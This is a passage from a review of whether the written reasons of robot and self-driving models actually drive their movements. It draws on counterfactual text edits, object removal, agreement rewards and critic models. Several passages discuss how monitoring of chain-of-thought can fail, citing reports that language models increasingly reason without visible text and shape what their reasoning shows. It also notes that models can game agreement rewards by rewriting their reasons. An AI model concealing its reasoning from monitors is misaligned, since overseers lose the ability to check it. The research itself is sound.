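Some robots write a good plan and then fail to carry it out. In *Do What You Say*, Wu and colleagues found that their robot's plans were reliably correct on familiar tasks and that most failures came from the movements. They added a check that runs each time the robot writes a new step of its plan.

The network proposes ten sequences of actions, and a simulator predicts the result of each. A separate model, GPT-4o, receives the written step, an image from the start of the task and the predicted final image, and judges whether the step would be complete. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes. This method succeeded on 94 to 97 per cent of familiar tasks and beat the other methods by up to 15 points on new combinations of tasks.

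Checking proposed movements against the plan gives the plan some influence over what the robot does, although agreement between the two does not by itself show that one caused the other. If someone changed "pick up the soup" to "pick up the butter", GPT-4o should reject the sequences that pick up the soup. The plan would then help determine what the robot picks up, even if the network ignored it when proposing movements. An engineer can therefore make a stated goal more faithful without knowing how the network works inside.

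This only works if at least one of the ten sequences fits the plan and GPT-4o recognises it. If the plan is wrong, the check makes the robot better at carrying out a wrong plan. The check also doesn't cover what happens between the two images, so a sequence that scraped the arm across a hot stove could still pass if the soup ended up in the basket. Outside a simulation, the robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings to predict what each sequence would do.

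### Robots that benefit from text they never write

Engineers often justify reasoning text by showing that it improves performance. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, tried to find out why it does. They trained robots on the same demonstrations but used the reasoning text in different ways. These are some of their average success rates:

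| Reasoning text in training | Writes text when running? | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Before every action | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Before actions, but missing from some examples | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| In a separate stage before learning to act | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |

In simulation, a robot that had trained with text but wrote none did as well as one that wrote text before every action. Training on the text had improved its success rate by nine percentage points. Learning to describe the scene and the task probably gave the network better internal representations, which it then used for movement.

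Reasoning can be useful without being faithful. Training on written reasoning helped the silent robot, but written reasons could not have caused its movements because it wrote none. If its manufacturer added a display of reasons, the robot would be no less successful, and the reasons might have nothing to do with its movements. Better performance after training on reasoning therefore does not show that the reasons a robot gives are its actual reasons for moving. Taatgen and Lee's simulated air traffic controller similarly learned where to look from an instruction it later stopped consulting.

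DeepThinkVLA shows the same pattern. Yin and colleagues trained one version without text, and it succeeded 93.8 per cent of the time. A version trained with text succeeded 97.0 per cent of the time when it wrote the text and 96.5 per cent when the text was blanked. So 2.7 of the 3.2 points gained by training with text remained when the text was removed.

Writing still helped on real robots. The robot that wrote text succeeded 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent for a silent one that had trained with text before most of its actions. The silent robot more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Chen and colleagues suspect that the simulated tasks were so alike that the network could absorb the reasoning and no longer needed to write it out. The robot that wrote sometimes described objects wrongly and still succeeded, so it cannot have depended on every sentence.

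*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) tested the idea with many more recorded robot runs, almost 980,000. It recommends training with reasoning text but leaving it out when the robot is operating, because writing it is slow and mistakes in the text lead to mistakes in the movement.

It also compared different kinds of text on a benchmark where the basic robot succeeded 19.0 per cent of the time. Adding descriptions of movement raised success by 4.1 points, and adding the gripper's path through the image raised it by 4.8. Goals, plans and subtasks each lowered it by about a point when used alone, though these drops may be too small to mean much. A supervisor would probably most want to read about goals and plans, but engineers who care only about performance have little reason to keep them unless they help in combination with other text.

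A robot trained this way can still write if someone switches the text on. But if it moved with the text off, an explanation written later would come from a separate run of the network. Like a driver's explanation a minute after a swerve, it might be correct, but the only way to test it would be to change the scene and see whether the robot's movement changes as the explanation predicts.

### When a robot needs the words

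Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a language model's reasoning text must sometimes reveal how the model reached its answer. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next word. Some problems, such as certain kinds of arithmetic, need more steps than that, but the model can solve them by writing down intermediate results and using them later. If it cannot do the task any other way, those results have to appear in the text, where a monitor can look for them. According to Trinh and colleagues, the 2025 experiment forced a wrong intermediate step into a model's text, and the final answer changed accordingly.

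The argument covers only work that the network cannot do without writing it out. A model might need to write out a long calculation but not its reason for doing the calculation. Similarly, a robot could write an accurate list of steps for clearing a table without explaining why it started with the knives.

An engineer can remove a robot's text to get some idea of whether the robot needs it. DeepThinkVLA hardly needs its text on the standard LIBERO tasks, so picking up a named object in plain view does not seem to meet the condition. Fine control of the arm does not meet it either, because ordinary VLAs produce the same kinds of movement without writing anything, and DeepThinkVLA's text is too general to specify 70 numbers.

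Chen and colleagues also gave a robot meaningless extra tokens in place of reasoning, which added computation but no new information. Its success rate fell from 67.4 to about 64 per cent. A shortage of computation probably wasn't limiting the robot on these tasks, although meaningless tokens cannot store intermediate results as written text can.

Tasks with unfamiliar objects or awkward obstacles come closer to meeting the condition, since robots that wrote no plan did worse on them in the real-world tests. But those robots still succeeded often enough to show that the text was helpful but not strictly necessary. A long plan with many dependent steps might be a better candidate, particularly if the robot has to work out quantities or the order of the steps.

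Memory may provide the strongest case for faithful reasons. Wu and colleagues' robot writes down which steps it has finished, and the network receives its previous text along with the new image. If such a robot had to add salt to a soup once, it couldn't see from the image whether the salt was already in, so its only record might be the line saying that it had added it. If someone deleted that line, the robot would probably add salt again, so "I have already added the salt" would be a faithful reason for not adding more. None of these experiments isolated a case like this. DeepThinkVLA could not keep such a record, because it writes each new text from only the current image and the instruction.

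Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the network. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading language models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The report is about language models, and the robots described here use much smaller networks. But VLAs are built from models trained on language and images, so a later robot might be able to plan a task without writing the plan down, even if an earlier one couldn't. Engineers would need to repeat the tests on each new model.

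Greater ability would not help the soup robot in the same way, because it could not work out whether it had added the salt if neither the image nor its other inputs showed this. Its designers could remove the need for the written record by giving it another form of memory, such as latents carried over from one moment to the next, but a supervisor could not read those.

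## Driving models that state a reason for each manoeuvre

A tabletop robot may need language to know which object to fetch, because the camera image doesn't show which one is wanted. A car needs language less often, because a red light or a stopped lorry is in plain view, and a network trained on enough recordings can learn to brake for either without writing anything. So when a driving model writes "stop for the red light" and then stops, the sentence may not have influenced the stop. In 2026 several groups investigated this by changing what the models had written, or what their cameras showed, and measuring how far the planned path moved.

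### Three ways to connect text and motion

Nvidia described the first of its reasoning models for cars in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) and later released a successor, Alpamayo-1.5. Both write one sentence and then plan about six seconds of driving:

1. The network receives recent camera images and a record of the car's own motion.
2. It writes a sentence that links a decision to a cause, for example a nudge to the left because a stopped truck is blocking the right side of the lane.
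3. A second, smaller network starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into 64 pairs, one for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature, which is how sharply the path bends.
4. Software turns the pairs into positions and headings for the car to follow.

In road tests, the whole cycle took 99 milliseconds. One sentence accompanies 128 numbers. The smaller network can use the images and the recent motion as well as the sentence, and nothing in the design forces it to use the sentence.

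Nvidia set rules for the reasons in its training data. From a list of 15 decisions, a labeller picks at most one about speed and one about direction, and may cite only causes that were visible in the two seconds before the decision. This excludes reasons such as "sunny weather" and anything the driver had not yet seen. But the reasons are still an observer's guesses, as in Zawalski and colleagues' robot data. The labeller, which for most of the data is a language model such as GPT-5, also watches the six seconds after the decision to find out what the car did.

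Language models that label driving scenes may identify too many causes. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to mark which objects were influencing a car's behaviour in *CausalDriveBench*, a set of test questions about driving scenes. They counted an object as an influence if removing it would have changed what the car did. Human reviewers had to correct 46 per cent of 3,189 scenes. Nine-tenths of the corrections changed whether an object counted as a cause, most often by reclassifying a cause as merely visible. It is unknown whether GPT-5 made similar mistakes in Nvidia's data, but a network trained on labels with such mistakes would learn to name prominent objects that had not affected the driver.

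In *AutoVLA*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025) use a single network to generate both reasoning and driving movements. They sorted short vehicle movements into 2,048 types and added each type to a language model's vocabulary, as if it were a word. The model generates its reasoning first and then movement tokens in the same sequence, so each movement is conditioned partly on the reasoning. It can skip the reasoning in simple situations. Its inputs include a navigation instruction such as "Turn Left". The researchers generated the training rationales with a larger model, which they gave the correct driving action as a hint.

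ORION answers three rounds of questions, in which it describes the scene, lists the important objects and recommends an action. In a fourth round, it processes the images and all three answers together and compresses the result into a latent. A separate planner then computes the path from this latent. The text can affect the path only through the latent, and a person cannot read the latent to see which parts of the text it retains.

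### How far an edit moves the path

The most direct comparison of these designs is by Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They let each model write its reasoning, changed the text, and had the model plan a path from the changed version with the same images. They did this in five ways:

- **Delete:** remove the text.
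- **Filler:** replace it with meaningless tokens of the same length.
- **Swap:** insert a decision sentence from another scene.
- **Mistake:** have a language model rewrite the decision as a different one, such as "nudge right" for "nudge left".
- **Negate:** contradict the decision using a fixed template.

To compare two paths, they measured the distance between the car's positions at each matching moment and took the average. If *w* is a position on the original path, *w′* the corresponding position on the new one and *H* the number of positions, then

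D = (1/H) × (|w₁ − w′₁| + |w₂ − w′₂| + … + |w_H − w′_H|)

Engineers normally use this quantity, the average displacement error, to compare a model's path with a human driver's. Here both paths come from the same model, so a large value means the edit had a large effect, not that the car drove badly.

Any change of wording might disturb the path a little, even if the meaning stays the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore also had each model plan from a paraphrase of its own text, and subtracted the distance that the paraphrase produced. They then divided the remainder by the distance the path moved when they blanked the cameras:

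effect = (D for the edit − D for the paraphrase) / D for blank cameras

For Alpamayo-1.5, the strongest edit moved the path 0.639 metres further than a paraphrase did, and blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 metres. The effect is 19.46 per cent. These are the results for all the models, calculated from the published averages over 799 scenes in one dataset (DriveLM) and 349 in another (PhysicalAI-AV):

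| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

AutoVLA's path changed most when its reasoning text was removed or made meaningless, and much less when the text named a different manoeuvre. The path seems to depend more on whether reasoning is present than on what it says. One possible explanation is that AutoVLA's training examples contained either full reasoning or a short fixed phrase saying that none was needed, so an empty space was an unfamiliar input. ORION's path also changed more when the text was missing than when it was wrong, but both effects were small.

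Alpamayo-1.5 shows the reverse pattern. Deleting its sentence made no more difference than rewording it, but all three ways of changing the decision moved the path by similar amounts. DeepThinkVLA, the tabletop robot, was somewhat similar in that it did well with blank text and worse with wrong text. Alpamayo-R1 is harder to interpret because rewriting the decision moved its path by 15 per cent, but negating it moved the path by only 3 per cent, although both changes contradict the original. If the meaning of the sentence determined the path, the two changes should have had roughly equal effects.

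### Whether blank cameras are a fair yardstick

Even the strongest change to the meaning of the text had less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues conclude from this that reasoning and action are weakly coupled, but the comparison is less informative than it looks.

A driving model needs camera images both to choose a manoeuvre and to carry it out, so blanking the cameras removes information needed for both. Editing the stated reason leaves the images intact. Even if that reason completely determined whether the car changed lanes, the car would still need the images to stay on the road while doing so. No sensible design would therefore score 100 per cent, and nobody knows what a model with perfectly faithful reasons would score.

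The answer would also depend on the manoeuvre. If an edit reverses a half-metre nudge that lasts two seconds out of six, and the car follows it fully, the two paths are a metre apart for a third of the time. The average distance between them is then 0.33 metres, or about 10 per cent of Alpamayo-1.5's blanking effect. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second was going to brake to a stop over five seconds, and it follows an edit to carry on instead, the average distance is about 12 metres, more than three times the blanking effect. An overall average of 0.64 metres could therefore come from a car that responds slightly to every edit, or from one that ignores most edits but fully follows a reversed stop in one scene out of twenty.

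Blanking the cameras also changes Alpamayo-1.5's path rather little, about as much as a small misjudgement of speed would. A car that drove one metre per second too fast for six seconds would be about three metres from its original path on average. With the cameras blanked, the model still receives the car's recent motion, and on an ordinary road it can do quite well by continuing that motion. Blanking is useful for putting different models on a common scale, and the contrast between Alpamayo-1.5 and ORION does not depend on it. A better way to judge whether 19 per cent is a lot would be to compare the edited path with the path the same model plans in a real scene that calls for the edited manoeuvre.

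### Removing the object named as the cause

Manalu and colleagues tested whether the stated cause was the real one. They erased the object each model had named as its reason, removing it from every relevant camera image, and ran the model again. They used an image editor that also removes shadows and reflections, and discarded scenes in which some trace of the object remained, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

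None of the models kept citing the missing object. This is encouraging because it means the text depends on what is in the images and is not a stock phrase for that kind of road. However, the planned path did not always change when the stated reason did. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but it planned much the same path. If the path stays the same when the truck is removed, the truck was not the cause, and neither stated reason was faithful.

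The researchers inspected the outputs by hand and give examples but no rates, so it is unclear whether the truck is typical or one of a few failures. They also left the record of the car's recent motion unchanged. If the car had already begun to slow down for an object, that record would still show it slowing after the object was gone, and the model might continue to brake for that reason alone. The sentence would then have named a real cause, which affected the network partly through the car's earlier movement.

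### Left, right and the end of the path

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether a model's unedited text matched its planned path. For every scene in which the text committed the model to going left or right, they looked at which side the path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Scenes where the path ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
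| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

Taken at face value, the test result means that Alpamayo's statements about direction are no more accurate than chance, but the test may not be able to detect the kind of movement those statements describe. The published examples of failures are nudges, which Nvidia defines as temporary moves to pass an obstacle, after which the car returns. After six seconds the car may be back on its original path, even if it carried out the nudge faithfully.

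The endpoint test is even less reliable on a bend. A car that travels 60 metres round a left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres ends up about 3.6 metres to the left of its initial heading. If it also nudges half a metre to the right and stays there, it still ends about 3.1 metres to the left, so under the endpoint test its movement contradicts the stated nudge to the right. Manalu and colleagues describe no correction for the shape of the road. The direction of a nudge has little to do with the direction of the bend, so a model that carried out every nudge perfectly could score about 50 per cent, roughly what both Alpamayo models scored.

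The seven-metre gap for AutoVLA suggests that many of its statements were about turns at junctions, which are easy to detect from an endpoint. Because AutoVLA scored high on the second dataset, the choice of scenes cannot be the whole explanation, but the choice of statements still could be. The comparison would be fairer if the researchers measured each car's greatest sideways distance from the centre of its lane as it passed the obstacle. Until someone does that, 71 out of 155 is weak evidence that Alpamayo's movements don't match its words.

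AutoVLA's path matched its stated decision in nine cases out of ten, yet changing the stated decision hardly moved the path. Both can be true because the text and the path have a common source. If the navigation instruction is "Turn Left", the network can use it both to write that the car should turn left and to choose movements that turn left. Its training encouraged this, since the larger model that wrote the rationales already had the correct action. If the text is replaced with a sentence from another scene, the network can still use the instruction to produce the turn.

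AutoVLA's text isn't necessarily false. "I am turning left because the route goes left" would be a faithful reason if a different instruction would have sent the car another way, even though the sentence itself had no effect on the turn. Manalu and colleagues did not change the instruction, so they did not test this. Their edits do show that nobody should expect to control AutoVLA's driving by changing what it writes.

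### Speed responds to the text in one model

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran ORION and the two Alpamayo models in a driving simulator and first scored how often the text agreed with the car's speed, rather than its direction. ORION did best, with 74 to 100 per cent agreement depending on the situation and the distance to the hazard. Alpamayo-1.5 did much worse in some cases, dropping to 13 per cent when it was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car. This was mainly because it braked early and was already crawling while still generating instructions to slow down.

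When they replaced the text, the ranking reversed. On an empty road, they gave ORION text saying that a pedestrian was standing in the lane and that it should stop. ORION drove faster, averaging 8.2 metres per second instead of 6.5. They also found a passage of ORION's own writing that shortened the distance it planned to cover in three seconds by an average of 0.43 metres. The same passage with its words shuffled into nonsense shortened the distance by 0.42 metres, and a version with every word replaced by "depicts" shortened it by 0.82. The text affects ORION's path, but not through its meaning. ORION's words and speed agree because both respond to the same images.

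Alpamayo-1.5's planned path changed with the content of the text. On the same empty road, a sentence about a pedestrian in the lane shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 metres, and one about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 metres. A sentence about the road being clear lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the researchers kept inserting the sentence about the car while the model drove, it had covered 20 metres less than usual after about six seconds. Reinserting the model's own sentence by the same method did not change the planned path, so the editing procedure itself did not cause the effect.

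The researchers then put obstacles on the simulated road and kept inserting the claim that the road was clear. Without the false text, Alpamayo-1.5 stopped every time. With it, the model hit a pedestrian standing near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. It never hit a stopped car that filled the lane. The text could therefore override the camera input when the obstacle was small, but not when it was large.

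Nvidia trained the Alpamayo models on real roads, and the simulator's images differed from their training data. A network that gets less information from its cameras may rely more on its text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat these effects as upper bounds. Manalu and colleagues used real footage and found smaller effects relative to vision, but both studies found that the meaning of the text matters most in Alpamayo-1.5, less in Alpamayo-R1 and very little in ORION. The studies appear to conflict over Alpamayo-1.5, whose text influences its speed in one and fails to predict its direction in the other. The endpoint test may explain this, or the text may control braking better than steering.

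### A result that doesn't fit, and a hypothesis that fits only some models

Chembu and colleagues tried a similar replacement on a single scene. They gave Alpamayo-1.5 rationales that called for incompatible behaviour, and its planned path did not change, even when they hid parts of its input. This contradicts both of the larger studies, but one scene is too little evidence to outweigh hundreds. A dominant obstacle in the scene might explain part of the result, but the network should have relied more on the text when it had less visual input. The new text may not have reached the part of the network that computes the path.

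Their main experiment was broader, but it tested whether models that drive well can also explain driving. They asked 13 models 7,285 questions about cause and effect in driving scenes, such as whether the car would have gone ahead if the light had been red, and compared the answers with how accurately each model planned a path. The two were unrelated (r = −0.1). Alpamayo-1.5 was among the more accurate planners but answered only 37 per cent of the questions correctly, where guessing would score about 46 per cent. Cosmos-Reason-2, the general-purpose model they compared it with, scored 71 per cent. However, Alpamayo-1.5 was not trained to answer quiz questions, and answers in the wrong format counted as wrong. A correlation across models also can't show whether any one model's stated reason affects its driving. The result does mean that good driving is no evidence that a model can explain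 driving, or vice versa.

In 2025 Xurui Song and colleagues proposed a general explanation, the Reasoning–Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. According to Manalu and colleagues, Song's team trained driving models with and without written reasoning, images, and text inputs describing the driving context. The models still planned well without the reasoning or even the images, but planned worse without the text inputs. Song and colleagues concluded that the reasoning is a by-product of planning rather than a step in it.

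ORION fits this hypothesis well, and AutoVLA fits it fairly well. Alpamayo-1.5 does not, since changing the meaning of its sentence changes its path. Song and colleagues compared models with different training. That comparison can show whether learning to reason is useful, but not whether a particular model uses the sentence it has just written. The evidence on usefulness is mixed. In Nvidia's tests on difficult scenes, a small version of Alpamayo-R1 planned paths 0.87 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.99 for the same model trained without reasons.

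### Rewarding agreement

Nvidia uses reinforcement learning to tie the sentence to the path. The model tries many outputs and learns from a score, part of which comes from simple rules. Software translates the planned path into basic actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended behaviour from the sentence, and gives one point if they match in both speed and direction and none otherwise. The *Alpamayo-R1* paper reports that this training raised agreement by 37 per cent. A model can earn the point by changing its path to match its sentence, or its sentence to match a path it would have planned anyway.

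Foutter and colleagues examined whether reinforcement learning improved a model's stated reasons as well as its driving. For 200 scenes, an annotator compared what an Alpamayo model had written before and after this stage of training, judging whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the later text was better. But the later version often planned a better path even when its text had not changed or had become worse. This shows that a model's driving can improve without its explanations improving, although one annotator and some very small subgroups are not enough to establish how common this is.

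They then trained a critic, which they call Pinocchio, to detect bad reasoning. It is a small vision-language model that makes the five agreement checks described earlier, such as whether the description fits the scene and whether the path fits the justification. It learned from labels written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the check. Foutter and colleagues used Pinocchio's verdicts as part of the reward for a driving model of their own. This table gives the share of outputs that passed all five checks on about 20,000 German scenes, after training only on American ones:

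| Reward used in training | Passed all five checks | Average distance from the human driver's path |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Path accuracy | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Similarity to an expert's reasoning, judged by a model | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

The reported gains of 4 and 18 per cent are differences in percentage points between the last row and the two above it. The larger gain is substantial and came with a small loss of accuracy. The smaller one is less impressive, because Gemini both supplied the labels for Pinocchio and scored the final test. A model that had learned to reproduce Gemini's judgements would score well whether or not people agreed with them. The Pinocchio model also described the scene less accurately than its closest rival, but a closer match between its path and its text offset this.

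None of these scores measures faithfulness directly. If the judge is reliable, a model whose path depends only on its text, and whose text depends only on the scene, must pass every check, so a failure is evidence that a model does not work this way. Passing is not enough to show that it does, as ORION illustrates. Its text and speed agreed most of the time, but its path responded even more strongly to the word "depicts" repeated over and over. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking agreement while the car is driving, which has the same limit. Such a monitor could detect a car that writes "yield" and doesn't slow down, but if the car did slow down, the monitor could not tell whether it was yielding for the reason it gave.

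Foutter and colleagues did run one test that changes the scene, in which they painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 images and had Gemini judge the response. The Pinocchio model both recognised the hazard in its text and responded appropriately in 7.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5, but this is about five scenes against three, too few to establish a difference. The Pinocchio model's path was an appropriate response in 32 per cent of scenes, while its text was appropriate in only 18 per cent. In at least some cases, then, the car avoided something that its stated reason left out, even after training meant to prevent this.

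### Whether a manoeuvre is slow enough

A lane change takes several seconds, while Alpamayo-R1 generates a sentence and plans a path in a tenth of a second. The limit Ericsson and Simon described for people, several hundred milliseconds for each step of thought, doesn't apply to a network this fast. A car could generate a reason before almost any manoeuvre, even an emergency swerve that a human driver would have to explain afterwards by guesswork.

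*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, describes long written reasoning as too slow for real-time driving, and notes that designs which drop it may keep the performance gain but lose any link between reason and action. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) shortens the text to between two and six tokens, such as DECELERATE or RED_LIGHT_HOLD, which feed the network's path generator. Such a token is quick to write and easy to swap for another in a test, but it contains very little information. Although RED_LIGHT_HOLD includes a cause, DECELERATE only names the manoeuvre.

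Since time is not the obstacle, the remaining question is whether training can make the network depend on its reason. Alpamayo-1.5 is the best evidence that it can. In the simulator, the same false sentences about a pedestrian or a car changed its planned distance six to eight times as much as they changed Alpamayo-R1's. According to Manalu and colleagues, the only difference between the released versions is that Alpamayo-1.5 had reinforcement learning, which would make the reward for agreement a likely cause. But Nguyen and colleagues report that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and more training data. Nvidia could settle this by releasing two versions that differ only in the reward.

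A more direct approach would be to use an intervention test in training, changing the sentence or removing the named object and rewarding the model only if its path changes to match. Foutter and colleagues included a reward based on swapped reasoning among their comparisons. The model trained with it passed their agreement checks about as often as one trained on path accuracy alone (43.9 per cent against 43.4), but they did not report whether its path had become more dependent on the text, as such a reward should make it. *Counterfactual VLA* has the model outline its actions, reason about whether they are safe, and revise them if necessary. Engineers can compare the plan before and after the reasoning, although a revision might come from processing the images again rather than from the text.

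Making the path depend on the text also has a drawback, because the text can be wrong. On an empty suburban road in the simulator, Alpamayo-1.5 generated text about speed bumps and animals that were not there, got stuck, and failed to finish the route in all four trials. When the researchers replaced its text with a sentence saying that the road was clear, it finished every time. Someone reading the original text would have learned what the car was acting on when it stopped, but would have needed another way to find out that there was no animal.

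## Humanoid robots: where language stops between slow and fast layers

A humanoid robot carrying plates across a kitchen must constantly correct its balance, whereas a car can wait a tenth of a second for its next plan without tipping over. The robot's designers can divide the work between a slow network that handles scenes and language and faster ones that move the body. Recent systems from the robot maker Figure and from Google DeepMind differ in how close to motor control they use language.

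### The three layers of Helix 02

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the control system that the company announced in 2026. It has three layers:

1. **System 2** interprets the scene, processes language and puts behaviours in order. It passes latents to System 1.
2. **System 1** combines these latents with input from cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips, and the positions of the joints. It sets a target for every joint 200 times a second.
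3. **System 0** is a network with 10 million parameters that keeps the robot balanced while following those targets. It sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second.

System 1 receives a set of numbers from System 2, not an English instruction, although Figure illustrates System 2's goals with sentences such as "Carry the bowls to the counter". A typist's slower loop also passes a goal to a faster one, but the typist can say the word she means to type.

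Figure's *Helix* describes the original 2025 version, in which the slow layer had 7 billion parameters and updated a single latent vector seven to nine times a second. The fast layer had 80 million parameters and used each vector for the next 22 to 29 commands. Figure trained the two layers together to reproduce recorded movements, using the errors in the movements to adjust both. This training favours whatever latent vector produces the right movement, whether or not it corresponds to anything a person could put into words.

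The fast layer also received the camera images directly, so even a perfect translation of the latent would have left out some of what controlled the arms. The instructions in the training data were guesses made in hindsight, like the reasons in the tabletop and driving data. A vision-language model generated them from clips of the robot, giving an instruction that might have led to each action.

System 0 is even further from language. Figure trained its 10 million parameters in simulation to imitate over 1,000 hours of human movement, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. An engineer could in principle have traced a motor command through that code to the rule that produced it, but nobody can trace one through the learned parameters in the same way.

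Knowing what each layer receives can still rule out some explanations. For example, System 0 has no camera, so seeing a cat could make the robot lean back only by changing System 1's joint targets. If a recording shows that those targets did not change, it is false that the robot leaned back because it saw a cat.

In Figure's main demonstration, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher over four minutes without human help. At one point it closes a drawer with its hip. Figure says this was because its hands were full. That may be true, but if the robot learned the movement from recordings in which an operator always bumped the drawer shut, it might do the same with empty hands. Figure could check by emptying the robot's hands and leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. The explanation comes from people watching the robot. The robot's instructions would show what it had to do, but not why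 it used its hip.

Figure's next model, Helix 2.5, may depend on language even less. Helix 02 started from a network already trained on images and text. According to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of Figure's announcement, Helix 2.5 started from random weights and learned first from data on human behaviour. Figure then trained a separate version for each of three chores, so the version that makes beds, for example, does not need a sentence telling it which chore to do. The three versions completed 237 of 420 trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 35 of 420 for versions that had not learned from the human data first.

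### A sentence for each action, but not for each command

A network that writes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second would take 0.2 seconds to write a 20-token sentence. Figure counts 61 actions in the four-minute dishwasher task, or about one every four seconds.

| Period | Sets of joint targets | Sets of motor commands |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one 20-token sentence (0.2 s) | 40 | 200 |
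| One action, on average (3.9 s) | about 790 | about 3,900 |
| The whole task (240 s) | 48,000 | 240,000 |

Writing a sentence for every action would take about 5 per cent of the time. The network would need to produce 4,000 tokens a second to write one for every set of joint targets, and 20,000 a second to write one for every set of motor commands. A tenfold increase in writing speed would not be enough for either.

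In the original Helix, the fast layer keeps using the latest latent while the slow layer computes the next one, so the robot could also keep moving while the slow layer wrote a sentence. But a sentence cannot cause anything that happens before it is written. If a cup slips from the robot's hand just as the slow layer starts writing, the cup will have fallen about 20 centimetres by the end of the sentence. If the robot catches it before then, the fast layers must have done so without those words.

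Language can still explain some fast movement, because a short text can state a rule that governs many commands. Suppose a robot carries a bowl of soup for ten seconds and writes, "I am keeping the bowl level because it is full." That sentence covers 2,000 sets of joint targets and 10,000 sets of motor commands. The reason is faithful if the robot would have let an empty bowl tilt. It explains why the wrist stayed within a narrow range, but not why the wrist turned two degrees at a particular moment.

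A rule can also correctly describe a controller that has never put it into words. Chapman's geometry describes a fielder's whole run with a single rule, and if fielders follow it, they do so without knowing it. Researchers might find a similar rule by experimenting on a robot's fast layer, and the robot could then repeat a correct explanation that it had not worked out itself.

As with the driving models, having enough time to write a reason does not make it faithful.

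### Written instructions in Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind's system uses sentences where Helix uses latents. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes two models. An orchestrator talks to the user, plans the task and checks whether each step has succeeded. It sends instructions in ordinary language to a VLA, which moves the robot.

If someone asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator might look up the weather forecast and send the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA can then write its own thoughts before it acts, breaking the instruction into steps of a few seconds, such as picking up the jacket, and sometimes into simple movements, such as moving the gripper left.

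Readable instructions make it easier to find out which model made a mistake. In tests on long tasks, the researchers separated bad plans and instructions from good instructions that the VLA failed to carry out. Planning and action failures each occurred at a rate of 9 per cent, and failures to judge when a step was finished at 4 per cent. With a general-purpose model as the orchestrator, planning failures rose to 25.5 per cent. If a Helix robot picked up the wrong cup, nobody could tell by reading its latents whether the slow layer had sent the wrong goal or the fast layer had mishandled the right one.

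The instruction "Pack the rain jacket" specifies what the VLA should do, but not why. The reason may be the forecast. The orchestrator's reasoning text may mention rain, but to test that reason, someone would have to change the forecast to sunshine and see whether the robot still packs the jacket.

The VLA's thoughts don't necessarily include reasons either. In one published example, a humanoid packs objects into a bag, and each thought consists of the next step (such as picking up a tennis ball with the left hand) and a description of the movement (such as the left arm moving forward). When a water bottle slips from the robot's right hand and lands near its left, the next thought is to pick it up with the left hand. The thought doesn't include a reason for changing hands, though readers will naturally assume it was where the bottle landed.

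*Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) presents these written thoughts as a way to make the robot's decisions more transparent. The technical report describes its evidence for this as qualitative. The VLA made more progress on multi-step tasks with the thoughts turned on, but it might have reached for the bottle with its left hand regardless of what it wrote. Changing "left hand" to "right hand" in the thought, with the bottle in the same place, would show whether the wording changes which hand the robot uses.

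The descriptions of movement bring language closer to motor control than Helix does. They give directions for the arms, wrists and head, often with the word "slightly", but not distances or forces. A reader could predict which arm will move but not exactly where the fingers will close.

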